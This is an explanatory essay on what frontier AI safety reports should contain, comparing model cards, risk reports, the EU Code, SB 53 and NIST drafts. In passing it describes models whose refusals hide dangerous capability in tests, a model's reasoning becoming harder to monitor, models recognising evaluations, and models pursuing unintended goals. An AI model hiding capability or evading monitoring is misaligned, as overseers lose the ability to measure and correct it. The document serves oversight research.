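# What a complete frontier model safety report should contain: proposed standards, scoring and verification

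## What is a frontier model safety report?

In a frontier model safety report, the company that trained an advanced AI model describes the harm the model might do, the tests the company ran to assess that harm, and the safeguards it has put in place. Developers also call these reports system cards, model cards, model reports or risk reports. They range from a few pages to more than a hundred, and there is no accepted standard for what they must contain.

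The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. An unchanged model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI once better ones come out. The "general-purpose" part of the definition causes more difficulty for anyone writing a report. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays knows roughly what people will do with it and can measure how often it errs. When a model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer, its developer can't list its uses in the same way and has to choose which dangers to look for.

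### From model card to risk report

Safety reports descend from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, usually dated 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine learning model attach a one- to two-page record. They were worried that models make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides such failures, so the card reports results by group and by combinations of groups.

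The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They also left developers considerable discretion, which developers of frontier models still use. They did not present the list of sections as exhaustive, they conceded that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not require companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

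The original format works well for narrow tools. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card with evaluation details for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, a field where vendors had disclosed almost nothing. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argued in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms now have the information they need to use such a system effectively. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, is a co-author.

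Two pages became too short to document general-purpose models. OpenAI called its documents on the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and on GPT-4 in 2023 "system cards", where the "system" is the model together with the filters, tools and product around it. Developers later began publishing safety frameworks, which are standing policies on which risks they test for, which thresholds matter and what they will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea. Anthropic released the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025.

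Under safety frameworks, developers also use system cards to record whether a model has reached a capability threshold and what they did in response, a use that Mitchell and colleagues had not planned for. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports that OpenAI decided to treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, "High" in this area means that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat.

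The documents have also grown longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards average about 30,700 words. Their focus still varies, with some devoted mostly to capability benchmarks and others to safety tests or the model's behaviour. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have run it under different conditions.

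Companies publish a system card when they release a model, but much can change between releases. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and it may change its safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic has tried to cover these gaps with a periodic risk report. It ran a pilot in 2025, drawing largely on evidence up to 20 August of that year, and published the first report in the regular series, the *Risk Report*, in February 2026. The *Risk Report* goes beyond Anthropic's system cards in three respects: it examines safeguards and security controls as well as models, it covers all the company's activities, including models that only staff can use, and it judges the overall level of each risk.

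Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers models and events up to and including a coverage date, and Anthropic must publish it within 30 days of that date. The second report had a coverage date of 15 July 2026 and came out on 14 August, the last day allowed.

The two kinds of document depend on each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers the new model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and AI research. It refers readers to the August risk report for the danger that a model might pursue goals its developer never intended, so anyone who wants the full case for releasing Opus 5.5 has to read both.

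### The family of documents

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's standing rules: which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter, what it will do when a model reaches one | The developer | Once, with revisions from time to time |
| System card (also model card or model report) | One model or product: its abilities, test results and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | Usually on the day of release |
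| Risk report | The overall risk from all of a developer's significant models, including some it has not released | The developer; outsiders may review it | At intervals, whether or not a release is due |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Usually the developer | Before the decision it is meant to justify |

Safety reports can overlap with safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for instance, presents its section on misaligned models as a series of numbered claims, as a safety case does.

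Some of this documentation is now required by law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 make developers of the most capable models document how they handle severe risks, and New York has passed its own law, the RAISE Act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws.

### Who reads the reports, and what for

The first readers of a safety report are the developer's own executives. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report and decide whether the assessment is good enough for the company's plans to go ahead. Everyone outside the company reads a version it has prepared for them.

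Governments may receive more information than the public. In its 2023 guidance, the UK government suggested that developers give the authorities full information before training, during training and at deployment, and publish a trimmed version. The public version is trimmed because a detailed account of how testers drew out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it, while a summary of the test results still informs the public. Officials can use what they receive to spot risks that a company has missed, or to decide where to press for more.

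Legislators mostly work from public information, and they compare what companies disclose. In September 2026, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models and called the company's earlier answers insufficient. A week before, OpenAI had published a full technical report on a similar failure of its own, and the letter asked Anthropic to commit to one "of comparable depth". The letter concerned incidents rather than a model release, but legislators can use one company's system card to judge another's in the same way.

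Customers have to decide whether to build on a model and what protections to add. There is some evidence that documentation affects these choices. *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But those models are free for anyone to download and their cards are mostly short, so the finding is weak evidence about a bank or a hospital choosing between two commercial systems with 30,000 words of documentation each.

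Outside researchers read these reports to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and they sometimes find that it doesn't. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its claim that AI systems automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Few readers can do this kind of work. Campsie and colleagues note that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's analyses of single system cards are often as long as a book, and they take this as a sign of how hard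 the cards have become to follow.

Rival developers can learn from one another's methods and may also feel pressure to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices at one company push others to adopt them, and that publishing detailed risk analyses improves public oversight. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this claim. His main evidence is about hiring. He reports that rivals became much more interested in a practice after a few recruits told them they had joined Anthropic because of it. That interest doesn't show that the rivals adopted the practice, and he gives no example of a thorough risk report having the same effect.

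### Completeness, test quality and conduct

All of these readers ultimately want to know whether a developer is handling its models safely, but a report is only indirect evidence of that. A report is complete if it includes every item required by a given standard. The tests behind it are good if they would have found a dangerous ability had there been one. A complete report, good tests and safe conduct by the developer can each occur without the other two.

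A hypothetical developer, Larch, publishes a safety report on a new model. The standard it follows lists 40 items, and Larch supplies all of them, from the threat model (who might use the system to cause harm, and by what steps) to the names of the testers. The biology test has 200 questions about handling dangerous pathogens. Larch said in advance that a score of 60% would trigger stronger safeguards. The model scores 48%, and Larch releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

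The problem is that Larch tested the public version of the model, which is trained to refuse alarming requests. It declined 80 of the questions, and Larch marked each refusal as a wrong answer. The model got 96 of the other 120 right, which is 80%. If it would do equally well on the 80 it refused, a user who gets around the refusals would have a model that scores 80% on the whole test, far above the trigger. The report contains no false statement, and Larch may even have printed the number of refusals. A grader working through the 40 items would still give full marks, because the standard requires Larch to report a biology test, and Larch did.

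A better test would have measured the model's full ability. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out that ability. One common step is to test a version with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign.

In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its framework, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities to be low. Readers could assess that judgement only because Anthropic had disclosed the gap, though disclosing it did not make the tests stronger.

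A company's conduct can be better or worse than its testing and reporting. Larch might have applied its strongest safeguards anyway, out of caution, in which case a bad test would have done no harm. Another company might test very well, publish only two pages and still act responsibly. A third might test well and report in full, then fail to run the safeguards it describes.

Something close to that last case came to light in 2026. Anthropic's February report lists real-time classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with biological or chemical weapons, among the protections on its more capable models. The August report disclosed a large gap in this protection. The classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Disclosing this made the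 August report more complete, but it also revealed an eleven-month lapse in conduct.

According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. Outside checks can reduce that dependence, though it matters what they check. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, the review will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Larch might well pass such a review, because it set its threshold in advance and then followed its own rule.

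## What do researchers, evaluators and developers propose that a report must contain?

Larch's imaginary standard had 40 items. Real proposals range from a couple of sentences to a list of 100 indicators, mostly because they were written for different purposes. Some were meant to show the public how a company builds a model and what happens to the model afterwards. Others were drafted as a legal minimum that every large developer could meet.

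Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, proposed the longest list, with 100 indicators: 32 on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 33 on the model itself and 35 on its release and use. They borrowed the idea of a regular public report from social media companies, which had published figures on government requests and removed content since 2010. Those companies chose what to count, so their reports were hard to compare and tended to favour them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted one fixed list, written by someone other than the company filling it in.

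METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) has a narrower scope. It covers information that helps outsiders see the risks, which would presumably exclude data workers' wages, one of the 100 indicators.

Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, outlines a law under which a developer would publish a system card with each new model, summarising its test procedures, the results and the safeguards that its safety framework requires. The developer would also certify that it had followed its safety framework. Clause 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets far more demanding requirements for the company's own risk reports. The difference is easier to understand given that the proposed law would bind competitors under threat of civil penalties, while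 Anthropic's board can amend the policy.

Two official texts are useful for comparison. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on each of their most advanced models (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by Future of Life Institute). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a public "transparency report", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Every developer covered by the law must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

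In the table, "no" means only that the text does not list the item for the report itself. A developer may still include it.

| Item | Bommasani and colleagues | Anthropic's proposed law | Anthropic's own policy | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and version | Yes, in detail | No | Partly: which models the report covers | Yes, in detail | Yes, briefly |
| Threat models | Partly: a description of risks | No | Yes, with the criteria for choosing them | Yes | No |
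| Test methods and results | Yes | In summary | Yes | Yes, with sample outputs | In summary |
| Safeguards and their tested strength | Yes | Safeguards only | Yes | Yes | Partly: steps taken under the safety framework |
| Security | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal deployment | No | No | Yes, for the riskiest internal models | Partly: how the company has used the model | Separately, in confidence |
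| Incidents | No | No | Partly: lapses in safeguards | Separately, to the regulator | Separately, in confidence |
| Remaining risk | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: a summary of risk assessments |
| The release decision and who took it | Partly: how the developer decides | No | Yes: the reasons in the report, the approvers in the policy | Partly: how the company decided | No |
| Outside review | Yes: third-party tests | No | Partly: outside tests "as appropriate" | Yes | Yes: how far outsiders took part |
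| What was withheld | Yes, with reasons where possible | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with brief reasons | The regulator sees nearly everything | Yes, with reasons |

### Tests and safeguards

All five texts call for test results and say something about safeguards. They differ in how much a reader could do with the answers.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a developer should publish the prompts, code and other resources behind a score. Their example is Google's introduction of Gemini, which compared the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4's. Google had shown Gemini 32 worked examples and let it reason in writing, while GPT-4's score came from five examples without written reasoning. Anthropic's proposed law and SB 53 call only for summaries, which could easily omit such details.

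Signatories of the Code have to explain how they ran each test, what the tasks were, how they scored the answers and how they elicited the model's abilities. (A separate standard, STREAM, goes into finer detail for tests of dangerous capabilities.) Signatories must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office wants them. This requirement takes little work to meet and is surprisingly good at revealing problems, though five samples can't show how common a problem is. Five random samples from Larch's biology test would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one refusal, and an official who saw that Larch had marked a refusal as a wrong answer would know what to ask next.

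Proposals on safeguards differ mainly in whether a report must describe a protection or show that it works. Bommasani and colleagues compared their indicators with six government policies of the time and found that five required a description of safeguards. Their own list adds a demonstration, an evaluation and a third-party evaluation. Anthropic's policy requires a discussion of how effective each protection is. Under the Code, a company compares the risk with its safeguards in place against the risk from the model at full ability, which gives readers some idea of how much the safeguards reduce that risk. If nearly all of the reduction comes from one filter, the most important information in the report is how strong that filter is.

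Only the Code and Anthropic's policy make security part of the report. A thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's filters or account checks, so a report that relies on those protections is incomplete unless it covers the chance of theft. Under the Code, the developer states which attackers its security should stop and explains how its measures stop them.

### Internal use and incidents

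A model can do harm before any customer has access to it. Staff might misuse it, someone might steal it, or the model itself might misbehave while working on the company's systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued for these reasons that companies should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and be more open about models they haven't released.

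California legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure under SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill. Large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and CalMatters notes in its digest of the bill that these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Even the confidential version seems to have affected what people expect a developer to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical company, based mainly on the EU Code. The August edition's section on model reports covered their contents and updates. The November edition also draws on SB 53 and adds a heading for "internal use risk reports". METR says the template doesn't represent its own recommendations.

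Of the five texts, only Anthropic's policy promises the public a regular account of internal deployment. If the company starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The Code partly covers internal deployment too, since signatories describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But they send that description to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

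None of the texts requires a general list of incidents in the main report. Under the Code, a company reports a serious incident separately, describing the chain of events, the harm and the model's role, and including a root cause analysis. SB 53 has its own confidential channel, and the final bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, excluding near misses from them. Bommasani and colleagues also preferred a separate system, modelled on the US drug regulator's database of side effects.

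This separation is practical because an incident may need a response within days, but it means that someone reading a system card can't tell whether the safeguards it describes have recently failed. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring each risk report to cover noteworthy cases, even temporary ones, where the company's protections differed from its previous description of them. This requirement covers the gap in the classifiers on contractors' conversations, but it might not cover an attack that got past a properly working safeguard.

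### Remaining risk and the decision to proceed

Bommasani and colleagues mostly want developers to report facts. The Code and Anthropic's policy also require developers to judge how much risk is left and explain why it is acceptable to go ahead.

For each threat model, Anthropic must state the risk that remains after its safeguards, regardless of what other companies are doing. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones, while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the chief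 executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

A signatory of the Code justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of the other four texts includes this list, which may be the most useful item in the table. Suppose Larch had written that its conclusion depended on users being unable to get around the model's refusals. Once someone published a reliable way around them, readers would have known that the report was out of date without re-examining the biology test.

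The texts are rather weak on who took the decision. The Code covers how the company decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision, but doesn't require the name of whoever made it. Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's proposed law would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, so readers would at least know whom to hold responsible if the company ignores the framework.

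### Disclosing choices as choices

A developer could fill in all eleven rows without revealing the decisions behind its answers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers constantly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Better science can inform these decisions but can't settle them. Reports often present them as ordinary technical steps, which makes it hard for outsiders to recognise them as choices and dispute them.

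Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it would rather overestimate the model's ability than miss a danger.

Larch counted refusals as wrong answers, so its model, which answered 96 of 200 questions correctly and refused 80, scored 48%. OpenAI's rule counts refusals as correct, which would have raised the score to 88% and triggered stronger safeguards.

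The Astra card also reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relied on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More testing could measure the loss more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much was too much. In Martino Lena's remaining example, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but objects that the public has to depend on it.

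Decisions about when to stop testing are probably the easiest to overlook. Two teams could publish the same score even if one stopped because its scores had levelled off after three weeks of attempts to raise them, and the other stopped because the launch date had arrived.

The Code already requires developers to justify some choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but Martino Lena points out that developers still decide what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps where developers can't avoid value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each developer would place its decisions in the taxonomy and give the principles behind them. The Office could then see which developers regularly choose differently from the rest and ask them why, but it would not tell them what to choose.

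This proposal may not add much. OpenAI had already disclosed its rule on refusals, so a careful reader could recalculate the score with the number of refusals. Technical decisions are also hard to separate from value judgements, and companies would have an incentive to classify awkward decisions as technical. And because the proposal sets no standard for a good justification, a company could write one bland sentence for every step. The stronger argument for the taxonomy is that it makes reports easier to compare. Few people will compare a rule on page 140 of one company's system card with a rule in a footnote of another's, even though both are public.

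### Objections to fuller reports

Writing all this takes time, and the people best able to write it are often those who run the tests and build the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies faced the same problem, and that some critics wondered whether the reports drew resources away from reducing harm. They don't estimate the cost for AI developers, but they reply that a single report could satisfy several governments. The six policies they examined matched their indicators 83 times but covered only 43 different indicators, so nearly half the matches were repeats. A common report would avoid that duplicated work but add 57 items that no government had required.

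Cost matters most for small companies, and the later texts reduce or remove their reporting requirements. Anthropic's proposed law would exempt start-ups, SB 53 requires a shorter report from developers below the revenue threshold, and the Code lets smaller firms provide less detail. Large developers can also save effort, because the Code allows one report on several closely related models and Anthropic's policy allows joint analysis of similar ones. A paragraph on who approved a release seems unlikely to be a serious burden for companies whose system cards already average 30,000 words.

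Disclosure can also reward a company for not looking hard for dangerous abilities. A developer that searches thoroughly will probably find some and then have to publish findings that journalists, competitors and plaintiffs can use against it, while one that runs a few easy tests can truthfully report that it found nothing. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, a group campaigning for stricter rules, the law requires large developers to publish the results of the catastrophic risk assessments "they conduct". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that the law also requires them to assess catastrophic risks, but each developer writes the framework that determines how thorough its assessments are.

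A fixed list helps to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues would keep the heading for every item a company declines to report, so that readers can see the omission, and would encourage the company to explain it. The Code applies the same idea to testing by requiring a developer that used no independent evaluator to show that it qualified for an exception. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, which is right, though outsiders would struggle to check whether it does. Under all of these measures, a company could still run a shallow test and report it in full without being caught.

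Legislators and drafters have also tried to reduce the penalty for candour. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Neither provision protects a company from bad publicity. Companies therefore still have an incentive not to look for problems, which is a strong reason to set minimum standards for the tests as well as the report. ARI goes further, arguing that transparency alone is insufficient.

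Companies also worry about trade secrets. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training data in 2023, citing competition and safety. The texts in the table generally allow a developer to withhold such information from the public if it says so and gives a reason. Readers then know that something is missing, but can't tell whether it would change their minds.

METR proposes tiered disclosure, in which a few trusted people receive sensitive details and the public receives less. Its January 2025 text accepts that openness can conflict with security and that companies needn't share everything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how the tiers can fit together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. The published version opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, no further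 redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can use that statement to judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the confidential details.

The official texts also use tiers of disclosure. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office an unredacted report, unless national security law prevents it, and publish summaries only "as necessary". Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes redacted versions. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions affected any of their disagreements with the company.

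That review is compulsory in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and the trust may choose a private review. The second is when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and the report is too heavily redacted for a public reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the trust decides whether the redactions are that heavy.

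## What do standards bodies and industry groups ask for?

Most AI standards cover how a company organises its work rather than what it tells outsiders. A management-system standard sets out the processes a company should have, such as a procedure for assessing risks and a person responsible for it, and an auditor can certify that those processes exist. Larch, the imaginary developer that marked refusals as wrong answers, could probably earn a management-system certificate without publishing anything about its biology test. A documentation standard lists what a document must contain, so any reader can check the document against the list.

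### Standards for running a company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known management-system standard for AI. SC 42, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, wrote it. To conform, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave out any that it can justify omitting. A few controls cover information for users and incident reporting, but none requires a company to publish test results or deals specifically with biological weapons or loss of control.

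Conformity is voluntary. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate, which means an outside auditor found suitable processes in the part of the company the certificate covers. The certificate is not evidence of how well any particular model was tested.

The European standards will carry more legal weight. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing them to support the AI Act. Companies won't have to follow them, but once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft to reach public consultation, that October, covered quality management. The standards are meant for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they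 have little bearing on frontier safety reports, which the Code of Practice covers for now.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, groups a company's work on risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST drafted it using three workshops and public comments. The framework is voluntary and meant for any sector, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

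The framework itself is too general to help much with catastrophic risk. NIST's companion profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, is more helpful. It names 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the most significant. The profile proposes actions for each organisation to choose from according to its own priorities, and a developer could follow both documents conscientiously without publishing anything.

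### NIST's draft documentation standard

NIST has also drafted a documentation standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight headings: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Only the identifying details are mandatory. Governance is "recommended" and the other six are optional.

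Larch could therefore conform to the basic template with half a page giving its model's name and version. If it chose to describe the biology test, it would have to do so under "evaluation", because the draft requires any information that matches a heading to appear there. This would make Larch's document easier to compare with other companies', but it wouldn't improve the test. The draft recommends accuracy but doesn't require it.

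The requirements are light because the template has to suit every organisation and every kind of model, including small predictive ones. "Profiles" can make them stricter for a particular use, region or level of risk by adding headings or making optional ones compulsory. The draft includes a default profile with more detailed requirements, but a company may modify it or use a different one.

A bigger problem for frontier reports is that Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model, which leaves out the classifiers that screen conversations and every other safeguard built around it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems when it commented on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July 2026 draft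 leaves that to future work because, according to NIST, system documentation is less mature and there was no principled way to choose which components to include. NIST may be right that the practice is immature, since the system cards developers have published since 2022 differ so much in length and focus, though they still offer plenty of examples to draw on.

Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST plans at least one more version. It will then submit the text to the US committee that takes part in SC 42, hoping SC 42 will adopt it as an international project. NIST explains in its outline for a companion standard on testing that it will have no more influence from that point than a typical contributor. Any resulting standard would still be voluntary and could be quite different from NIST's draft.

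### The Hiroshima reports and the Partnership on AI

Two other texts fall between the management and documentation kinds. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions and mentions risks including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participating companies answer a questionnaire on topics such as risk evaluation, security, transparency and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers online. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

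The common questions let readers compare companies. However, each answer covers the company as a whole, so a company can describe how it tests for biological risk without giving any model's score. Larch, for example, could truthfully write that it tests every model against a threshold fixed in advance, and leave out the results. This makes the questionnaire a poor substitute for a system card, though it is useful background to one.

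The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, published its guidance for foundation models in October 2023, with contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups. A developer selects its type of model and planned method of release, and gets a matching list of recommended practices. The lists are fullest for frontier models. The guidance addresses severe risks, and its practices cover documentation, including public reporting on a model's effects, as well as testing and staged release. But it is advice with no test of conformity, so a developer could skip any item and still say it had followed the guidance.

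### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, has published a narrower but more detailed brief on biological safety tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a test by who should see it. The brief is voluntary and reflects the member companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with outside experts.

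It is meant to limit information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is knowledge that would help someone cause harm, such as a working method for getting past a model's refusals. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a possibility they might otherwise have overlooked.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; field of biology; outline of the method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; how the results were calculated\*; main findings\*; limitations | Outsiders can judge and compare tests at little risk |
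| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; how testers enhanced the model\* | Experts can improve the tests, but the details could guide or attract people who want to misuse a model |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; details of training data; private datasets | Wider sharing would do more harm than good; some of the material is also proprietary |

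\* The tier may change with the results.

The starred items give developers a lot of discretion. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if the results show an exploitable weakness in one of them that could significantly increase biological risk. The developer can share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

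This is sensible for each result, but it means the public may learn least about the most dangerous models. The brief also doesn't ask developers to mark what they have moved to a more restricted tier, so a reader of a thin report can't tell whether the developer found something alarming or just wrote little. Requiring a note of each omission, as several proposals in the previous section do, would help, although the note might draw attention to a weakness.

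Threat models are another point of disagreement. The Forum would share full threat models only within trusted networks and keep the most severe ones mostly private. Anthropic's own policy includes threat models in its risk reports but allows redactions. The two positions are compatible if the public version outlines the threat models, but a developer could cite the Forum's brief to justify leaving out nearly everything.

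The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most clearly about elicitation methods. Many wanted these methods published, but the Forum put them in the second tier because it found too little consensus. It suggests that developers could instead publish general principles or the number of hours spent on elicitation. Without at least that much, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

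Some experts also argued that a developer should disclose more in every category when it claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. The details are less hazardous to publish, since there is supposedly no dangerous ability to reveal, and outsiders need them to check the claim. Larch's 48% is a claim of this kind. Even the basic tiers would require Larch to explain publicly how it calculated the score, and a careful reader might notice how it handled refusals.

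### What government institutes advise

Government testing bodies have been writing guidance on all kinds of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft in January 2026, covers tests that a computer can run and score. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and other institutes were still citing the first draft in July.

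One text that cites it is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and government bodies from nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. The paper's advice is for outside evaluators, but most of it would serve a developer equally well. It advises evaluators to record what they set out to measure, the model version, the settings, and each change they made to the prompts, with the reason for it. They should also report the statistical uncertainty and any sign that the model recognised it was in a test. Finally, they should tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, because using the same questions for both would inflate the score.

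In one item, the network asks evaluators to document whether a model's safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice given the test's purpose. This would have exposed Larch's mistake, because Larch would have had to explain why it measured a model's maximum ability with the refusals switched on.

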